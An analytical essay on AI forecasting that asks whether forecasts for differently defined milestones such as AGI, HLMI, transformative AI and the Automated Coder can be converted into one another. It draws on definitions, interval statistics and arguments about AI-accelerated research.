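# Can forecasts for differently defined AI milestones be converted into one another?

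## AI milestones and the question of converting between them

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date or a probability for a milestone, which is a defined event in AI's development or its effects on the world. They do not all choose the same milestone, so forecasts that seem to conflict often concern different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, gives a hypothetical example. A researcher predicts "AGI by 2030", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, because the researcher is dating a technical capability and the economist is dating a change in the economy.

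Someone who trusts the researcher's date but cares about jobs may want to convert it, which means deriving a forecast for one milestone from a forecast for another by applying the interval, the time between the two arrivals. For example, subtracting 2030 from 2045 gives an interval of 15 years, so a person who expects AGI in 2035 would expect the labour market to change in about 2050. The question is whether such conversions work, and if so for which milestones. This pair of forecasts suggests two problems. The economist named only a year before which nothing major happens, which fits a labour shock in 2090 as well as one in 2045, and the researcher did not say which definition of AGI they meant.

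### The milestones and their wording

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how to measure "most", so people judging in good faith could disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a far more exact definition. It covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked panellists whether, before 2100, more than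 half of them would agree that such a system exists, and when, so strictly speaking they were forecasting the panel's own future opinion.

Depending on the definition, "AGI by 2030" could be already true or decades premature. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). About four months earlier, the median LEAP expert had forecast AGI, as the panel defined it, for 2050. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

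*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used a new term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), to avoid the associations of existing terms. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant.

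AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, also uses the term HLMI but defines it more strictly. In its 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey in the series, acknowledges that its definition is "more demanding" than Müller and Bostrom's. A machine that matched ordinary workers in two thirds of professions, at ten times their wages, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall well short of AI Impacts'. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two. They define HLMI by "every task" in their summary and by "most human professions" in their chapter on definitions, then use the second wording to describe results from the AI Impacts survey.

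The AI Impacts survey also included a question about full automation of labour, which is reached when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better ..." than people do. The survey's dates for a 50% chance of full automation and of HLMI are 69 years apart, although the two sound like the same milestone. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither is about machines actually taking over the work. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey's wording rules out that requirement.

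The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who have mostly stopped using the word AGI, built its simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), around narrower milestones. The earliest of the main ones is the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it most plainly, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The formal test compares two versions of a present-day company, one with human coders and no AI, the other with AI and no human coders. If the second moves as fast as the first while spending 5% of its computing power on the AI, the AI counts as an Automated Coder.

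A Superhuman AI Researcher "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". Besides coding, it needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. It is compared with a company whose human researchers are all as good as its best one. Roughly, the company would rather have the automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.

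Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A system passes the test if, placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. When the group uses "AGI" on its recent charts, it means this milestone.

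Transformative AI is a different sort of thing, because its definition starts from consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had in mind AI whose arrival "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A longer definition in the same essay lists three ways to qualify:

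- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, at about human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages (as of 2016).
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

Karnofsky points out that the impact might come from a handful of domains, so transformative AI could arrive without AGI or HLMI. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand its scale, partly because the phrase "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller.

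### Capability, deployment and societal change

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to sort all this. A capability exists from the first moment any system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. Applied to the wordings above, the scheme gives roughly this:

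| Milestone | Source | Stage | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI | Capability | Systems that outperform humans at most valuable work |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Capability, edging into deployment | The system must be on sale, at a capped cost |
| HLMI | Müller and Bostrom | Capability | Able to do most professions |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Capability | Every task, feasibility only |
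| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Capability | Every occupation, feasibility only |
| Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | Capability | What a system could do if someone put it to work |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | Societal transformation, partly capability | A historic transition, or in the longer definition AI able to do most jobs |
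| Major labour impact | Sarma and colleagues | Societal transformation | Measurable change in the labour market |

Most of the named milestones fall in the capability stage. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more capability than OpenAI's AGI, whereas either would have to be deployed in the economy to affect labour. A conversion between forecasts has to account for the added capability, the deployment, or both.

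### Distributions, medians and intervals

A careful forecaster spreads the probability of a milestone's arrival over many possible dates. This probability distribution can be drawn as a rising curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The median is the year where the curve crosses 50%.

The LEAP figures make a good exercise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Supposing that it does, the experts' figures were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Drop the supposition and each figure shrinks by a fifth, to 20%, 40% and 60%. Even odds now fall somewhere around 2057, and anyone who quotes "2050" as the panel's median without the supposition is several years early. (This treats the panel's middle answers as if they were one person's beliefs, so it is only approximate.)

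Surveys add a complication because people use "the survey median" for the results of two different calculations. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI and took the median answer, 2040. The mean was 2081, raised by a few very late answers. Respondents could enter years up to 5000 but none in the past. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three points from each respondent, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%.

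The interval between two milestones has a probability distribution, just as each milestone's date does. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to suppose that HLMI exists and to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. The median answer was 10% for within two years and 75% for within thirty. Converting a forecast by adding a single "typical interval" ignores this spread. If transformative AI came from a few domains, as Karnofsky allows, and AGI came later, the interval from AGI to transformative AI would even be negative.

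### Two positions

Some readers treat the milestones as points on one progression. On this view, AI improves more or less across the board, and getting from one milestone to the next takes a typical amount of time. Each step also helps to bring about the next, because automated coding speeds up experiments, faster experiments lead to automated researchers, and those researchers improve AI at everything else. Economic effects follow after a further lag. If this is right, a forecast for one milestone more or less implies dates for the others, and a table of typical intervals could be used to convert between them. The AI Futures Project's model has the same sequence of stages, though the group does not claim fixed intervals. In its simulations, the period after the Superhuman AI Researcher sometimes lasts only months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power is available.

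Others deny that the milestones belong to a single progression. AI has a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so a system may pass one test easily and fail another that sounds no harder. The milestones also have different causes. Better models might be enough for an Automated Coder, but a change in employment may also require robots, factories, regulatory approval, reorganised firms and public acceptance, which may not keep pace with AI research. Those whom Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics can expect AGI soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. On this view, the interval between two milestones depends on circumstances that each forecaster pictures differently, so there is no reason to believe a date calculated by adding an average interval to someone else's forecast.

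The disagreement matters to anyone who pools or compares forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, which makes sense only if the two questions are about nearly the same event. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares forecasts from five kinds of expert. Two groups' forecasts could differ because the groups disagree about AI or just because they were predicting different milestones.

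People also use milestone forecasts to plan. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used, and labour and education policy to economic change. A labour ministry that has only an AGI forecast therefore needs to convert it into a forecast of economic change, or find a different forecast. Two milestones are commensurable when one can convert between their forecasts with an error small enough for the purpose. A ministry redesigning school curricula can probably tolerate a five-year error, but an AI company that wants its security in place before the Automated Coder arrives cannot.

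## What a conversion between two forecasts assumes

Suppose someone has forecast milestone A and a reader wants a date for milestone B. Write $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the dates when the milestones arrive, and $D$ for the interval from A to B. Then

$$T_B = T_A + D$$

This is true of any two events that both happen, because $D$ is just whatever time separates them. It becomes a conversion when the reader takes $D$ from somewhere else, such as a survey or a model, and adds it to the forecaster's $T_A$. Four things should then hold:

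1. A and B come in a fixed order, so the reader knows whether to add time or subtract it.
2. The reader knows $D$, or at least its probability distribution.
3. $D$ does not depend on when or how A arrives, or else the reader knows how it depends on these.
4. $D$ is the same for the forecaster who supplied $T_A$.

The fourth condition matters most when the aim is to compare forecasters. Predicting B requires an accurate interval, but working out what an economist thinks about B requires the economist's own interval, even if it's mistaken. If the economist expects AGI in 2035 and thinks it will take thirty years to affect employment, adding a colleague's estimate of five years produces a forecast of 2040, which may be neither person's view.

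How much a reader can infer about milestone B from a forecast for milestone A depends on what they know about how the two dates are related. They may know only which comes first, or they may know a typical interval, for instance that B tends to follow A by about five years. Or they may know the full joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of dates (say, 3% to A in 2030 with B in 2034). A reader can derive the order and the typical interval from the joint distribution, but not the reverse.

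### What definitions can settle

Sometimes the definitions of two milestones determine which can come first. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), artificial superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Any such system is also at least as good as the top experts, so it meets the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and superintelligence cannot come before that milestone.

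This kind of entailment sets only an upper limit on a forecast. A person who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 cannot consistently give superintelligence more than 30% by then, but any probability from 0% to 30% is consistent with the definitions. The definitions also don't determine how much time passes between the two milestones. The group's simulations use the same definitions in every run, yet the time it takes to reach superintelligence varies widely.

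Reaching one milestone also entails reaching another less often than their names suggest. A company that built a Top-Expert-Dominating AI and kept it in-house would reach that milestone before the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which must be on sale. Yet Top-Expert-Dominating AI sounds harder, because the institute's AGI doesn't have to match the very best experts.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* reproduces criteria from both. To count as weakly general, a system must, among other things, explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. General AI must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of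 knowledge and programming. The criteria for general AI don't include the game, so a system could qualify as general without qualifying as weakly general, however unlikely that is in practice.

### Typical intervals

The same post shows how hard it can be to derive an interval from published dates. Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in April 2026 and general AI in January 2031, about 57 months later. A separate, direct forecast of the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was 25.82 months. That is less than half as long, even though superintelligence should, if anything, arrive later than general AI.

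Commenters on the post suggested several explanations. Different people may have answered each question, or forecasters may have forgotten to update old answers. One commenter also pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians, even for a single, perfectly consistent forecaster.

An invented example shows why. A forecaster thinks that three scenarios are equally likely:

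| Scenario | A arrives | B arrives | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2035 | 7 |
| 2 | 2030 | 2050 | 20 |
| 3 | 2040 | 2041 | 1 |
| Median | 2030 | 2041 | 7 |
| Mean | 2032.7 | 2042 | 9.3 |

The medians are 11 years apart, but the median interval is 7 years, and B doesn't follow A by 11 years in any of the scenarios. The median for A comes from scenario 2 and the median for B from scenario 3, so subtracting one from the other combines dates from different scenarios.

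Means do subtract correctly, as the bottom row shows, but they are a poor way to report AI forecasts. A few very late answers can distort them, as happened in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Calculating a mean also requires a date for every scenario, including those in which the milestone never arrives. The model that Davidson (2023) extends in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* allows that no amount of computing power might be enough to train AGI. If the probability of that is above zero, the mean date is infinite.

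Forecasters don't always publish medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three summary dates for a milestone: the most likely year, the median, and the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. The last sometimes differs a lot from the median of the simulations. Subtracting one group's most likely year from another group's median would give a number with no clear meaning.

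Past technologies offer one way to estimate $D$. Sarma and colleagues report that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. They also warn against assuming that such gaps will hold for AI, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable systems might speed up their own deployment. $D$ could therefore be two to four decades or much less, and a range that wide is not much use for converting forecasts.

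### Why two separate forecasts are not enough

Publishing whole distributions rather than single dates might help, but less than one would hope, because separate distributions don't show which date for A goes with which date for B. Suppose the forecaster in the invented scenarios had published only that A is equally likely in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and B in 2035, 2041 or 2050. These dates can be matched one to one in six ways. The median interval from A to B ranges from 5 to 13 years depending on the match, and in two of the six matches B arrives before A in one scenario. The mean interval is 9.3 years in all six.

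Medical statisticians have the same problem. A trial can show how some patients fare with a drug and how others fare without it, but no patient is in both groups, so the trial doesn't show how the benefit varies from person to person. Without further assumptions, statisticians can only put limits on this variation. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) works out such limits for the difference between any two quantities whose separate distributions are known.

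Probabilities run into the same trouble. Imagine a forecaster who gives A a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and B a 40% chance by 2035 (these figures are invented too). A reader wants the conditional forecast, meaning the chance of B by 2035 given that A has arrived by 2030. The chance that both happen on time must satisfy a standard rule, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) sets out:

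$$\max(0.5 + 0.4 - 1,\ 0) \le P(\text{both}) \le \min(0.5,\ 0.4)$$

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 0.5 chance that milestone A arrives by 2030 and a 0.4 chance that milestone B arrives by 2035. The chance of both is then between 0 and 0.4. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of A shows that the two forecasts are consistent with any chance from 0 to 0.8 of B by 2035 given A by 2030. The chance is 0.8 if B never arrives by 2035 unless A has arrived by 2030, 0.4 if the two are independent, and 0 if B arrives by 2035 only when A has not arrived by 2030.

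Knowing that B entails A can narrow the range if the forecaster also gives the chance that A arrives by 2035. Suppose that chance is 60%. The forecaster gives A a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, so A arrives between 2030 and 2035 in 10% of futures. B can arrive by 2035 only if A has too, so at least 30 of B's 40 percentage points must come from futures where A arrived by 2030. The chance of B by 2035, given A by 2030, is therefore between 60% and 80%, which might well be precise enough. Getting an exact figure requires asking the forecaster the conditional question or modelling both arrival dates together.

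The AI Futures Project has such a model, and in its Q2 2026 update one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, used it to convert a forecast for the Automated Coder into one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Every run of the simulation has a date for each milestone. Halstead thought the model was overconfident about the Automated Coder, so he drew up his own distribution, cutting the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also adjusted some of the shortest and longest waits between the two milestones. Then he reweighted the runs to match his Automated Coder forecast, which gave him a distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

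A second forecaster might accept the three invented scenarios but give them probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. The same procedure then gives a median for A of 2030, the same as the first forecaster's, but a median for B of 2050 instead of 2041, because scenario 2 now has most of the probability. No rule that starts from the median for A alone, such as adding a single interval, could get both forecasters' medians for B right, even though they agree about what happens in each scenario.

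### Whether the interval depends on the date or the forecaster

Forecasters disagree about whether an early AGI would mean a short or a long wait for later milestones. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, takeoff (the period when AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it) tends to be faster after an early arrival. Feedback from AI research is at least as strong as in the group's older, more aggressive model in about 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027. One reason is that some of the model's inputs affect the speed of progress both before and after that point.

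Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the simulation, isn't sure this is right. He suspects that if AGI takes longer, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by the time it arrives, and takeoff could be extremely fast. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also links early AGI to a slower takeoff, though for a different reason. It argues that because only a handful of companies are at the frontier now, they would find it easier to coordinate and slow down.

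If the simulation is right, a forecaster who moves their AGI date five years earlier should move their superintelligence date earlier by more than five years, because the wait between the two also shrinks. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, they should move it by less than five. Adding a fixed interval to the AGI date would move the superintelligence date by exactly five years, which is correct only if the length of the wait doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

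The interval can also depend on how AGI arrives. Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. With a much lower estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI, that probability rose to 70%.

People also disagree about how long the effects of AGI will take to follow its arrival. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. Others expect radical new technology within months of full automation of research. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder version of AGI in mind, so their gap between AGI and superintelligence looks longer than it would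 under a stricter definition.

Among the people Cotra describes, those who expect AGI early often expect a long wait before the later milestone, while in the simulation early AGI dates go with short waits. Both can be true because Cotra compares people, and the simulation compares possible futures given one set of beliefs. But an average interval taken from a crowd would mix both kinds of variation, and it would be a bad guide to what any one member thinks.

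Forecasters can also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Adding one of its intervals to the date given by someone who expects government intervention would combine a forecast that allows for delays with an interval that doesn't.

### How much error is too much

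Even the order of some milestones is in dispute. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that once AI can do a researcher's entire job, it will also be feasible to automate most other jobs. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* replies that AI research may be automated relatively early. Davidson also expected AI research to be automated before the wider economy.

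In a last invented example, a forecaster considers two worlds equally likely. In one, AI automates research in 2029 and remote work in 2031. In the other, it automates remote work in 2040 and research in 2042. Remote work is automated two years after research in the first world and two years before it in the second, so the average gap is zero. A forecaster who converted with that average would expect both milestones at once, which happens in neither world. Whether AI has automated research by 2030 distinguishes the two worlds, so a conditional forecast can be right in both: if AI has automated research by then, it will automate remote work in 2031, and otherwise in 2040.

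Still, the zero interval is never wrong by more than two years. The three scenarios in the earlier table convert much worse, even though A always comes before B. Adding 11 years to the date of A misses B by 4, 9 and 10 years, and no single number would keep all three errors under nine years. Adding 4 years gets two of the scenarios within three years but misses the other by 16. A pair of milestones may therefore convert quite well without a fixed order, because how widely the interval varies matters more.

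How commensurable two milestones are therefore depends on how much error a planner can tolerate. The milestones in the table are commensurable for a planner who can tolerate an error of ten years, but not for one who can tolerate only five. In the two-worlds example, a ministry redesigning school curricula could treat automated research and automated remote work as the same event. A company couldn't do so if it planned to tighten security around its research once AI had automated remote work, because in one of the two worlds it would act two years too late.

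The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Sarma and colleagues say that the right trigger for a policy depends partly on how bad it is to act too early compared with too late. If being late is much worse, as it would be for that company, a conversion that usually gives a slightly early date may be better than one that is right on average.

Some choices depend little on when AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at an early AGI also builds a community that could work on other problems if AGI comes later. By contrast, supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, when they may hold more influential posts. A donor choosing between the two could use a rough conversion if every plausible result fell after 2035, but not if the results ranged from 2028 to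 2045.

In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he plans around the arrival of AI capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could easily happen years apart. Treating them as one threshold may be fine for someone choosing a career, but a finance minister budgeting for unemployment benefits would need a separate date for when half of all people become unemployable.

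## Arguments that capability milestones follow one another closely

Toby Ord's single threshold makes sense only if the events grouped under it come fairly close together. There are two main reasons to expect this for milestones that depend on capability. First, the definitions overlap, so a system that meets one should come close to meeting the rest. Second, AI that can do AI research would speed up work on whatever it still can't do.

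### Overlapping definitions

AGI, HLMI and superintelligence all refer to AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. It is hard to imagine such a system that couldn't bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution. So if any of the three has arrived, transformative AI is also here or very near, at least if "transformative" refers to what AI could do rather than what it has already done. On this argument, a forecast for any one of these milestones is also evidence about when the others will arrive.

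A forecast of HLMI in 2050 can't be converted into a date for transformative AI, because it only sets the latest date. AI might already have become transformative in 2035 through its effects on a few domains. Ruling out 2035 requires the further claim that AI moves quickly from transforming a few domains to mastering all of them, which can't be established by comparing definitions.

A 2023 literature review by Epoch AI listed ten forecasts under the joint heading "TAI/AGI" (TAI is short for transformative AI). Staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted the model or forecaster behind it, then averaged the results. The combined median was 2089 for the five forecasts based on models and 2045 for the five based on judgement. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts were for "slightly different things", but did not adjust any of the dates to account for this.

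Some of the differences were more than slight. The AI Impacts survey gave a date for HLMI, and Karnofsky gave one for transformative AI. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, had forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. One of the models estimated when a human brain would be emulated in software, which, as Epoch AI pointed out, transformative AI doesn't require. Another estimated when the economy would next move to a faster mode of growth, so using it to forecast AI also required guessing whether AI would be the cause.

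Treating different milestones as the same event probably did little harm when comparing forecasts based on judgement. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040 and Karnofsky's was 2060, while Metaculus's median for AGI was 2039. When forecasts of one event differ by twenty years, a gap of a few years between two events is hard to detect. Differences in definition can still affect the dates, though. Cotra's median moved from 2052 in her earlier model to 2040 partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She had also become more confident in deep learning, and we can't tell from the published medians how much of the twelve-year change came from each.

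### How automated research would bring milestones together

The argument that milestones will follow one another closely rests on the idea that AI will take over AI research. If getting from one milestone to the next takes ten years at today's pace, it would take five years at twice that pace and one year at ten times. As AI got better at research, each interval would be shorter than the last, so milestones that would have been decades apart would arrive within a few years of each other. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, was writing about an "intelligence explosion" (Toner, Beers et al., *When AI Builds AI*, 2026).

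*Six milestones for AI automation* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) breaks the process into steps. It begins with a thought experiment about what would happen to a field of work's output if every person were removed. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors and combine harvesters do nothing on their own. AI reaches adequacy in a field when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can just about keep going by themselves, however badly. Machines can be very useful without being adequate. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without machinery, but that machinery isn't adequate because it can't produce anything without them.

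A field reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing all its people. People may still be better at many important tasks at that point. The field reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only adds cost for anyone who wants the most wins per dollar.

Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything it takes to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She thinks these two fields are likely to set the pace for all the others. In April 2026 she expected roughly this:

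| Level | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, possibly already reached | After research supremacy |
| Parity | A couple of years after adequacy (median early 2030) | Median mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within another year | Last of the six |

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt lists the two medians alongside similar forecasts of his own.

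Cotra thought research adequacy might already have arrived, because AI agents could run for long periods, direct other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of these agents might make a little progress in AI research over several years, even if they also wrote a lot of terrible code. It would be hard to tell whether AI had reached adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to AI that was barely adequate. At parity, the world would in effect have millions of AI researchers instead of thousands, so she allows only a year between parity and supremacy.

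Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that the AI produced by this process would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough machines for AI to operate. Reaching the last milestone, supremacy in production, would also mean reaching many others. Making chips and everything they depend on takes such a wide range of skills that AI with this supremacy would, in her view, beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result.

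Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart. Greenblatt's are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes winning wars, a gap of almost four years. Redwood Research explains that gaps like these tend to overstate the waits forecasters expect. Each wait has some chance of being very long, and when one follows another, those chances add up and push the later median back. Suppose two successive waits each have a 50% chance of ending within a year and a long tail of later dates (specifically, independent exponential distributions). The median for the first milestone is one year from now and the median for the second is about 2.4 years from now, a gap of 1.4 years, although the median wait between the milestones is one year.

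The difference is bigger in Greenblatt's own forecasts. The medians for research parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but the median wait between them is only around 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035. This condition shortens the wait because Greenblatt expects faster progress after parity if it arrives early. Subtracting published medians therefore tends to overstate the typical interval, here by a factor of about two when parity comes before 2035.

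### What a doubled pace of progress requires

There is now evidence that the feedback has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's AI improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation. The public report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also imprecise, as METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

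Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra treats AI's capability as the product of two things, the computing power that goes into training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Let algorithms improve at rate $a$ and computing power grow at rate $c$. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires a new rate for algorithms, $a'$:

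$$a' + c = 2(a + c), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Cotra puts this ratio at perhaps 2.5 to 3. That range fits if computing power had been contributing 50% to 100% as much as algorithms.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra widens her range to two to three times the old rate of progress, which would require researchers to be four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports, put the figure at about twelve.

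So researchers who work ten times as fast reach the next milestone in about half the time. If $a$ and $c$ are equal at the start, and we ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, researchers working a hundred times as fast would make AI improve about 5.5 times as fast, so a step that used to take ten years would take a little under two. On these assumptions milestones do come closer together, but by much less than one might expect from the number of AI researchers.

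Even so, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her April dates may therefore be too late, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If the feedback is stronger than she thought in April, the gap of two and a half years between her parity medians is probably too long as well.

### Disagreement about the strength of the feedback

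Experts disagree about how far this process can go. Toner and colleagues report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. The report describes four:

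- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the research and raises its productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold, and eventually a thousandfold. It soon gets past any bottleneck.
- In a fizzle, AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back all the rest. If people must still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast.
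- With an expanding pie, research may go very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

The interval between the same two milestones could differ greatly between these cases. AI might go from research parity to research supremacy in months in an explosion, but take decades or never get there in a fizzle. The last two pictures also create a problem for Cotra's scheme. If research includes even one essential task that AI can't do, research would stop without people, so AI hasn't reached adequacy even if it has made research many times faster. AI could then pass milestones based on tests of knowledge or programming years before the first milestone based on doing without people.

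METR's finding, which came more than a year after the workshop, makes an early plateau look less likely. But a doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or progress towards a bottleneck that allows a fivefold speed-up at most. Toner and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that people who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress can both explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those expecting slow progress could blame a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame clumsy software that someone would soon fix.

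Toner and colleagues do suggest a way to learn about the intervals as AI advances. They rank the tasks of AI research in levels, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next may provide some evidence about when it will reach the top. This is a modest form of conversion that takes its intervals from AI research rather than from a survey or the history of electricity. However, evidence about the upper levels may not appear until shortly before AI automates research completely, and when they wrote, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

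In a model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, the timing of later milestones depends heavily on how fast AI improves at one part of research taste. The model splits research taste into two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale. AI can practise this with quick feedback, because the larger run shows whether the choice was right. The second is telling whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast at the second skill, the predicted date is twenty months later, in February 2029.

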